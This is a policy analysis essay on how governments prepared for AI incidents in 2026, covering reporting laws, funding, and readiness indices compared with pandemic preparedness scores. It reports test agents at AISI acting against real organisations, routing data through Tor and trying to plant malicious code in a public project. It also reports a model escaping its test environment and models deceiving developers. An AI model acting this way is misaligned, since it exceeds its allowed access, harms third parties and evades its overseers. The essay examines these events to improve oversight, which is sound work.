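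Three days later, Narayan discussed the causes of the incidents in a statement and promised to consider stronger protections, but did not mention any duty to report. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. According to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, senior officials admitted at a hearing the next day that the government had still not decided how or when to act. Byrne was arguing for legislation, so this is a critic's summary, but it fits the wording of the announcement.

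In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already said it planned to ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control might be failing. In November the MPs listed the lack of a reporting duty among their ten gaps, and at the end of that month Burnham included rapid reporting in his principles.

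Four months after the first incidents, British officials still depended on developers to report incidents voluntarily. Four months is a short time to write a law, and ministers already had a suitable bill before Parliament that they could amend, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The delay is therefore weaker evidence against the government than the starting point. In July 2026, 18 months into the AI plan and with 38 of its 50 recommendations met, nobody in the UK had a duty to report an AI system escaping control.

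### How AISI handled its own incident

AISI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to solve a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on seven models. Testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

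AISI responded quickly once it noticed the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reading through the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the project, helped it clear up what the agents had left behind, and contacted others who were affected.

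AISI contained the incident about an hour after the alarm, but up to three days after the agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. An organisation reporting its own performance would naturally choose the shorter time, so an outsider checking incident response should ask for both.

The three days passed because nobody had built monitoring of the tests as they ran. The alarm came from the ordinary monitoring that protects AISI's systems. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. A completed item can also stop working in this way, without anyone changing it. A scorecard in early 2026 could fairly have listed AISI's safety procedures as in place, and they would later have become inadequate.

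The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work about nine weeks later. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made the three changes it had promised, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On 23 October AISI published a further analysis of why the model had behaved as it did. For two months Britain's best testers could not run some of their most important tests, and for 17 days of that time they also lacked reliable access to the newest American models.

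AISI has published a review of the incident and its own account of the fixes. It also said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, which would provide an outside check.

The incident is not clear evidence against AISI, although the government's own testers caused it. A country with no testing body could not have had this incident, but it also would have had nobody to notice a similar one. AISI said in its report that it was reviewing past tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed, so its earlier clean record is uncertain too. Security incidents may also have gone unnoticed in the government AI projects for which five European audit offices reported none.

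### Money for a team that did not exist yet

In the 7 September statement, Narayan committed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to "build a UK Government agentic AI ...". The second implies that the government did not yet have such a capability. The statement does not give the amount for each programme.

Clifford's list has no item on incident response, so this money will never affect the completion rate. The omission is partly explained by timing, since Clifford wrote the list in 2024, before anyone had seen agents behave like this, but it would have been reasonable to ask for an emergency desk even then.

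HM Treasury's October package includes £415 million for four AI security items: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that finds vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents in defence. None of the four is explicitly for incident response. The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield should reduce the number of successful attacks, but someone will still have to manage those that occur.

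By mid-October the work had begun. The Cabinet Office wrote that the NCSC and AISI were looking at how the government should respond to incidents involving agents. It warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments have designed their systems for, and that officials would need new expertise. The programme had funding and a question to answer, which put it near the start of the results chain.

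Narayan (2026) seems well aware of the difference between making a commitment and having the capacity to meet it. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* describes how Parliament's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called that modest and insufficient, though important in principle. A new incident response team could be about as thinly stretched.

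### An attack on a government department

The summer's incidents happened in tests, but in the autumn Burnham confirmed an attack outside testing. In April Narayan (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, told an MP that the UK had "robust measures" to protect critical infrastructure and essential public services. In October *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported a much gloomier view from the same minister. The two statements are compatible, since people who run good defences still expect some attacks to get through. By the end of November attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and the state pension.

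Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Investigators had not finished, and he based this judgement on the attack's speed and nature. He had ordered an urgent investigation and asked the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) went online that evening.

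The government also promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that will commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's new rules should cover government services. The bill will require hospitals and energy companies to manage cyber threats, but it evidently did not already cover government services.

Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the previous Saturday, and expected to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Being able to phone the heads of leading AI companies over a weekend gives a prime minister an advantage in a crisis, but these contacts are personal and a successor might not have them.

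In the letter that Burnham asked AISI to publish, as Self reported, AISI's directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress might appear only once the acceleration was under way. If they are right, a government that relies on incident reports for its first warning could act too late to slow it down.

### Washington had incident response on its list

America's AI Action Plan, the July 2025 list that the Wilson Center later recounted, covered incident response, which Clifford's list left out. Its section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to build AI into the standards and tools of incident response teams. It also called for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its response playbooks to cover AI, and encouraged agencies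 to share information about AI vulnerabilities. The plan separately recommended a centre where critical infrastructure operators could share threat intelligence.

So an American completion rate at least includes incident response, though the Wilson Center's overall figures don't show results for these items separately.

Indirect evidence suggests that the work was unfinished. On 17 November the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force to convene AI developers, NIST, CISA and others for a national effort on AI-enabled cyber threats. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The committee wanted NIST to write guidance and standards for defensive AI tools and CISA to speed up their adoption. The request covers more than incident response, but the senators would have had less reason to make it if they had seen a mature federal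 capacity in place.

The letter also cites evidence from real incidents, not just tests. According to the committee, major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents getting into customers' accounts, and in some cases could not tell whether an agent was working for the customer or for a criminal. AI had also helped to uncover decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and governments and companies had shut down sites to fix the flaws. The committee argued that finding flaws faster does not help much when installing the fixes can take weeks or months.

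Washington's main response to the summer's incidents was a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Auditors could find incidents that a company had not disclosed, if the standards require them to look and the company lets them.

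Advocacy groups had asked for more two weeks before the signing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others told senators in a joint letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. The groups want binding law, so they have an interest in the first claim, but officials could not easily disprove it. In November, members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus, citing the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The caucus plans to bring experts together to brief lawmakers quickly after an incident.

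American officials had stronger tools than British officials for controlling access to models. But the two governments had about the same ability to learn about incidents, because neither had a national law requiring developers to report them.

### Who has to report what

Some places do have such laws. The table compares them with a bill in Congress and with the UK.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
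|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
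| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER bill | AI developers | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control without harm | The federal government | 72 hours | A proposal in July 2026 |
| UK | Nobody | Nothing specific to AI | – | – | Under consideration |

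The EU asks for the most detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the EU code, developers who sign it must report an incident's timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems.

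California's SB 53 probably would not have produced reports on most of the summer's incidents. Under that law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to draw out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends largely on harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue over whether stealing a company's confidential data is serious enough.

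The laws also put the duty to report on developers, but some of the incidents happened at outside testers. AISI is a government tester that uses other people's models. OpenAI has described another case at Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, where a set-up mistake let models reach the public internet. A developer can report such an incident only if the tester tells the developer about it.

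*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER bill, argues that the bill would close the first gap. The commentary counts four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the July escape. But the commentary also points out that no networked environment is truly secure, so a strict rule could produce many reports of trivial leaks, and a small team of officials might miss the important one.

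Other industries have dealt with this by using two reporting channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine cases from safety-critical industries, including how mandatory thresholds and voluntary reporting fit together and how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. AISI is similar in that it has technical staff and no power to punish anyone. Its critics describe this lack of power as a weakness, but it might make AISI a good place to send near misses if a regulator took the serious cases.

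The deadlines in reporting laws are also long compared with the incidents. AISI's agents were active for about three days, so a 72-hour deadline starting on the first day would have expired as the episode ended, and a 15-day deadline long afterwards. Such deadlines help officials learn from an incident, but containing one depends on the organisation running the model.

Ordinary law fills some of the gap. British data protection law generally requires the organisation that held the data to tell the regulator within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk, whatever caused it. A company hacked by an escaped agent might have to report the theft without knowing that an agent was responsible, while the agent's developer, which did know, would have no duty to say so.

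It is too early to judge the laws by the reports they have produced. California's emergency office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many reports the office has received, if any.

### Rehearsals

Governments have done little in public to rehearse for AI emergencies. In June 2024 CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, in which officials and companies talked through a made-up emergency. It held another that September and drew on both for a January 2025 playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information during an incident. The exercises were mainly about attacks on AI systems, but in the summer of 2026 AI systems carried out attacks without their owners' knowledge.

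This is still one of the better examples of an exercise leading to something useful. Officials tried a response, wrote down how it should work and published the result. But on a completion count, "hold an exercise" and "publish a playbook" would both have been finished by early 2025, and the count would give no one a reason to repeat the exercise with agents in it.

Britain had not reached that stage by October, when the NCSC and AISI were still working out what a response should look like. AISI's July incident could serve as the script for a first exercise. An organiser could start an agent's activity on a Saturday, as in July, without telling anyone, and record when someone noticed, whom they told, and who had the authority to ask an American developer to shut the model down. AISI is full of specialists and still took three days to notice the July incident, so a hospital or a pensions department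 might take longer.

### How much came from ordinary cyber security

Much of what worked in 2026 was general security and code review rather than AI policy. AISI caught its agents because ordinary security software flagged odd traffic. The malicious code failed because a volunteer carefully reviewed changes to a software project. AISI admits that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The NCSC, which gave AISI technical advice and published guidance on AI agents in August, deals with cyber attacks of every kind.

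Security funding also came from outside the AI plan. The UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a ministerial statement from January, introduced a separate plan backed by £210 million to improve the security of public services. Ministers wrote it in response to conventional attacks. One, on a company that runs blood tests for the NHS, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The Cabinet Office also says pilots using AI to defend government systems helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A country with a strong cyber agency and no AI plan might have handled the summer about as well as Britain did.

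AISI's incident shows a limit to that argument. General monitoring took three days to catch the agents, and monitoring designed for AI tests might have caught them on the first day. AISI's researchers needed until late October to understand why the model behaved as it did, and few cyber agencies employ people who could do that work. Ordinary cyber security seems to be enough to stop a clumsy agent, but nobody yet knows whether it would stop a more skilled one.

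The incidents can't show whether completing recommendations helps. There were only a handful, and most involved American companies, so it isn't possible to compare how countries with high and low completion rates handled the same emergency. Reporting was also voluntary, so OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI look worse than any organisations that kept quiet. A government that wants honest reports has to be careful about how it treats the first ones it receives.

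## International readiness indices and how similar scores fared in the pandemic

National completion rates are hard to compare because each government writes its own list. International indices avoid this problem by using the same questions for every country. Their scores would be more useful than a count such as 38 of 50 recommendations completed if they could predict how well governments cope with AI incidents, but there have been too few incidents to test this. Public health researchers have been able to test a similar index. In October 2019, three organisations scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic, and Covid-19 reached nearly all of those countries within six months.

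### Three AI indices

The best-known AI index comes from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that also advises governments. The latest edition of its Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. It measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The United States comes first with 88.36 out of 100, followed by France, the UK, the Netherlands and South Korea.

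The published totals are consistent with weights of 25% each for AI infrastructure and for the development and spread of AI in the economy, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. Resilience is closest to the three capacities because it covers preparation for new risks to national safety and security. But it also covers AI's social, economic and environmental effects, so safety makes up less than a tenth of the total.

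Denmark has the highest resilience score, ahead of the UK and the US, both of which have a public body that tests frontier models. Kenya scores 70.74, above Canada's 67.57, although Canada has promised C$50 million for a safety institute. Kenya may well be better than Canada at managing AI's effects on society, but it is probably not better at examining a new model.

Much of the evidence comes from documents. In their chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues count 29 countries that have an AI strategy or are developing one. Thirteen countries have strategies that commit to monitoring risks, four have a detailed method for assessing them, and one, Kenya, belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The counts fall as the measures get closer to capacity, and even membership in the network doesn't itself show capacity.

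Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) used nine indicators to cover vision, governance and ethics, and digital capacity. Three of them recorded a document: a national AI strategy, an ethics framework and a data protection law. The cybersecurity indicator had some bearing on incident response, but none of the nine measured whether a government could test a model.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) built its index to show how smoothly an economy could adopt AI. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries with 29 indicators from eight bodies, including the World Bank and the World Economic Forum. IMF staff rescale each indicator with the formula

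(x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

so that the best country scores 1 and the worst scores 0. They average the results within four dimensions (digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics) and then average the four.

None of the 29 indicators records whether a country has an AI strategy, and none concerns the three capacities. One is the number of landline telephones per 100 people, which the IMF treats as a sign of mature communications and which makes up 2.5% of the total. Another, taken from an opinion survey, is whether the law adapts well to digital business. It can make up as much as an eighth of the total because the regulation dimension has so few indicators. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the scores of nine economies for which it had too little data, including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced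 AI chips.

The IMF advises against using its AI Preparedness Index to rank countries, partly because the index relies on perceptions. But IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* ranked India 72nd and China 31st, and listed Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) among the leaders.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the only one of the three that focuses on protecting people. Its three pillars are AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, and a local expert collected evidence in each. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* ranks Norway first with a score of 74.66, followed by Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands. The UK is seventh.

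This index also gives credit for documents, but its compilers looked for signs that governments had carried them out, such as budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring. They found such evidence in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. In Africa the share was about 66% for frameworks on labour and skills and 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. Some of the gap may reflect how new the frameworks are, since the evidence stops at September 2025.

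| | Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | IMF, 2023 data | Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 195 | 174 | 135 |
| Main sources | Policy documents and published data | Statistics and opinion surveys from eight bodies | Evidence gathered by local experts |
| Among the leaders | US, France, UK | Singapore, Denmark, US | Norway, Italy, Ireland |
| Credit for documents | Yes | None | Yes, with a separate check on implementation |
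| Closest to the three capacities | Part of the resilience pillar | Nothing direct | Part of the "trust and safety" dimension |

The Global Center on AI Governance criticises governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem and neglecting human harms such as misinformation. Those harms are real, and the centre found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. But a government also needs technical work to find dangerous abilities in new models. A country could do well on the centre's index with strong rights protections and nobody testing models for such abilities. The US, which has testers, scores only 53.34, below Uruguay and Colombia.

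### What a strategy adds to a score

Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the Oxford ranking after publishing an AI strategy, which Iida and colleagues credit with strengthening its readiness. The strategy probably had a smaller effect than the rise suggests.

Jamaica scored 50 for policy capacity and 40.09 overall. Trinidad and Tobago, which had not published a strategy, scored 23 for policy capacity. With that score, Jamaica's total would have been 2.7 points lower (10% of the 27-point difference) and it would have ranked 107th. With zero, it would have ranked 115th. The rest of Jamaica's rise in the ranking must have had other causes. A strategy may earn credit under other pillars, for instance by including plans to monitor risk, and Oxford Insights changed its method and added countries in the same year.

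A national AI strategy was worth much more under the old method. UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that the 2024 edition weighted its three pillars equally, and did the same for the dimensions within each pillar. Vision was one of four dimensions in the government pillar, and in the 2023 edition it consisted of a single yes-or-no question about a national AI strategy. With those weights, a "yes" was worth a twelfth of the total, or 8.3 points. The new method improves on this by limiting the whole policy pillar to 10 points, shared between the strategy, the resources behind it and international cooperation.

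Policy capacity can still affect a country's rank considerably, because many countries have similar total scores. Switzerland came 26th with a policy score of 39, lower than Jamaica's. A perfect policy score, like those of Egypt and Serbia, would lift it to 14th without any change in its laboratories, computers or officials' skills. Türkiye scored 77 for policy capacity, though The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*, citing the same index, reports that some commitments in Türkiye's earlier strategy remain unfulfilled.

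Iida and colleagues attribute Britain's third place to strong policy and cite the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan as an example. The plan had therefore helped Britain's standing abroad before the government published its count of 38 completed recommendations. Producing the plan was an achievement, but Britain would probably have ranked about the same if ministers had completed only ten of them.

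### How far the indices agree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices of AI and digital readiness. The average correlation among the five main ones was 0.47, and adding two newer ones on governance lowered it to 0.33. The index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, had almost no correlation (0.05) with the OECD's index of digital progress. India's highest and lowest ranks were 61 places apart.

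Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the indices measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) groups the Oxford and IMF indices under AI development and adoption, and the Global Index on Responsible AI under governance. Singapore is near the top of both adoption indices but scores 45.21 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, behind the Kyrgyz Republic, which Oxford Insights ranks 119th.

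The Oxford and IMF scores agreed most closely in Levy Yeyati's comparison, with a correlation of 0.93, so either one accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other. Yet only Oxford gave credit for AI strategies and ethics frameworks. Both scores probably reflect something more general, such as good administration, an educated workforce and reliable internet access. This general competence could well help a government in an AI emergency, but in that case counting its AI strategies adds little to a forecast of how well it would respond.

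Levy Yeyati mainly complains that governments "invest for the index", publishing glossy strategies and setting up showcase institutions because these raise their scores. The incentive exists, and the press follows the rankings closely. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported Egypt's rise of 14 places and its perfect policy score. But Levy Yeyati has few examples of a government that adopted a policy mainly to rise in the rankings, and is proposing a rival framework.

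Scoring errors can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. South Korea went from eighth to fifth and China from sixth to eighth. Cruz (2025) reported the Philippines' original rank of 49th in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. The corrected rank was 43rd, a rise of 13 places from the previous year, though the text of the corrected edition still gives the rise as seven.

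### What the makers have changed

Iida and colleagues think their Oxford Insights index probably understates China's abilities, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. They plan further changes to the method and invite governments to send in evidence of their work. These submissions should reduce errors about countries that publish little, but they also favour governments that can spare staff to prepare them.

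The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), the first edition of the Global Center on AI Governance's index, listed "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI" among its findings. The second edition separates frameworks from implementation more strictly. More than 150 researchers collected and checked the evidence, with funding from Canadian and British public bodies, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Canada scored well below the leading European countries, so there is no obvious sign that funding the index improved a country's score.

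WITSA, a global technology industry alliance, promises to measure what economies have built instead of what they have announced. Its *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026) scores 105 economies and deliberately publishes no overall ranking. The OECD (2026) introduced an index to track how governments carry out its recommendation on AI.

Improving the indicators, separating laws from their enforcement and correcting every error would still not show whether countries with high scores do better in an emergency.

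### Scoring countries for an epidemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the 2019 Global Health Security Index. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public sources. The questions covered outbreak prevention, detection and rapid response, as well as each country's health system, compliance with international norms and wider risk environment. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the three organisations concluded that no country was fully prepared.

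The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5, and Britain came second with 77.9. President Trump showed the ranking at a White House press conference on 26 February 2020. By the end of that year the US had recorded about 350,000 deaths from COVID-19, while New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had recorded 25.

Single countries are poor tests of an index, however. New Zealand is a remote group of islands that could close its borders, and Thailand, which came sixth, recorded fewer than 100 deaths in 2020. The index's makers replied that spring that it measured the tools a country had, which leaders still had to use. They added that the US had scored near the bottom on access to healthcare. The reply is fair, but it gives considerable support to doubts that such a score can serve as a forecast.

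The World Health Organization (WHO) has two assessments of its own, both based on the International Health Regulations, an agreement that requires countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks. In the first, each government scores itself every year and sends the result to the WHO. In the second, called the Joint External Evaluation, a government invites foreign experts to visit. Officials first assess their own country, then the visitors question them, inspect sites and agree with them on a score from 1 to 5 for each of about 50 indicators. The evaluation is voluntary, and about 100 countries had completed one when the pandemic began.

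### Early studies of COVID-19

Researchers soon compared the scores with death figures. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Infection*, Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had a greater burden of COVID-19, the opposite of what the index should have predicted. Abbey and colleagues, in *PLOS ONE*, found that the ranking was a poor guide to how OECD countries had coped.

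Haider and colleagues (2020), writing in *Epidemiology & Infection*, tested whether the index and the WHO's external evaluation predicted how long each country took to detect its first case and how many deaths per million people it had up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, but neither predicted either outcome well. The risk of importing the virus from China explained most of the differences in detection time, and countries with more people aged 65 and over had more deaths.

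The result for age points to a flaw in the simpler comparisons. Suppose that the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that a fifth of the population catches it in each of two countries. The country where 20% of people are over 65 will have 2,160 deaths per million, and the one where 5% are over 65 will have 690. Suppose also that the younger country, being poorer, tests few people and records only one death in three. Its official figure will be 230, so its death rate will appear to be about a ninth of the older country's, although the virus spread equally in both.

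Preparedness scores are generally higher in rich countries, which have older populations and better records of deaths. A study that used official death counts without adjusting for these differences would therefore tend to find that preparation was useless, or even harmful, whatever its real effect.

### Excess deaths and age

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to remove both distortions. To deal with poor records they used excess deaths, the difference between the number of people who died and the number who would have died in normal times. To deal with age they calculated a ratio for each country:

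excess deaths ÷ the deaths expected if each age group had died at the rate seen in a reference country.

They then compared the ratios with the Global Health Security Index, adjusting for national income. In this comparison, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The same was true of several components, including prevention, detection and response. This is the best evidence that scores of this kind can predict outcomes.

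There are reasons for caution about this link. It appeared with estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, but not with those from the WHO or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had worked on the index. Many poor countries have no complete register of deaths, so the estimates for them depend on statistical models. If a model fills the gaps using facts about a country's wealth or health system, that could create part of the link.

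A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators was less favourable. It examined infections and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for age and other factors. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the external evaluation had a meaningful link with either outcome, but greater trust between people was linked to fewer infections. The researchers estimated that if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections, provided that trust was the cause.

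Better methods therefore did not settle whether higher scores protected countries. The two studies measured different outcomes. One used excess deaths, which include people who died because hospitals were full, while the *Lancet* study separated catching the virus from dying of it. A modest protective effect seems plausible, but a country's score was not a reliable guide to how that country would fare.

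### Self-scores and visiting experts

Comparisons of the WHO's two instruments, such as one by Tsai and Katz (2018) in *Health Security*, suggest that the scores rise and fall together but that governments tend to rate themselves higher than visiting evaluators do. Australia's auditors found a similar tendency when they checked recommendations that agencies had described as implemented. If countries overrate themselves to a similar degree, their self-scores can be useful for comparing them but still be a poor guide to how much any of them can do.

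At least one AI measure already works like the WHO's self-assessment. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores AI maturity from governments' answers to a survey, which includes questions on strategies, oversight bodies and the use of AI in public services. Germany and the United States have no score because they did not take part. Taking part is only weak evidence that a government answered honestly, and the two missing scores are among those many readers would most like to see.

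There is no AI equivalent of the WHO's visiting experts. One would be fairly easy to organise among the countries with testing institutes, whose staff already work together. The visitors could ask to see a test in progress, the staffing figures and the log of the last incident. They would need clearance to see some of this, and even a government willing to be frank with them might want a say over what they published. The WHO's evaluations have the same weakness, because scores are agreed with the host country.

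Outside experts would score more honestly, but their scores would not necessarily be better forecasts. In the study by Haider and colleagues, the external evaluation did no better than the index.

### Choosing an outcome for AI

The number of AI incidents a country reports would be as misleading a measure of readiness as the official count of COVID-19 deaths. AISI looked for agents misbehaving in its own tests, found some and published the details, so Britain's record looks worse than that of a country that does no testing. Countries also differ in exposure. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, much as some countries had more elderly people, so it will have more incidents however good its officials are.

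Statisticians could correct the COVID-19 figures because they knew how many people die in an ordinary year. Harm from AI agents has no comparable baseline, because nobody has a long record of it and the number of agents in use changes too quickly for last year to be a guide. Insurance claims for cyber attacks might give a rough baseline for one kind of harm, but they would miss most other kinds, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

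Health researchers agreed that fewer deaths were better, but AI incidents have no common unit. An incident might be a stolen database, a faulty diagnosis or a model that escaped and did nothing, and adding these together would require deciding how many of one equal one of another. Detection time, which Haider and colleagues used, avoids that choice. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' activity in July, and an inspector could compare that figure with another organisation's, whatever the agents had been doing. But detection is only part of incident response, and its speed does not measure whether a government could make a developer change a model.

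The pandemic also reached almost every country within months, so researchers could compare 177 of them. With that many, they had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation as small as about 0.21. With the 11 countries that have AI testing institutes, the correlation would have to be about 0.76 for the same chance of detection, much stronger than the pandemic studies give reason to expect. One country's testers also protect others. If British or American testers find a fault before a model's release and the developer fixes it, people in countries with no testers are safer too, and those countries' low scores will seem not to matter.

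Researchers could get a larger sample by comparing organisations instead of countries. An audit office could score the preparations of 70 public bodies, the number Israel's comptroller surveyed, and then stage the same unannounced exercise in each. With that sample, it could detect a correlation of about 0.33 between the scores and the time staff took to notice and stop the problem.
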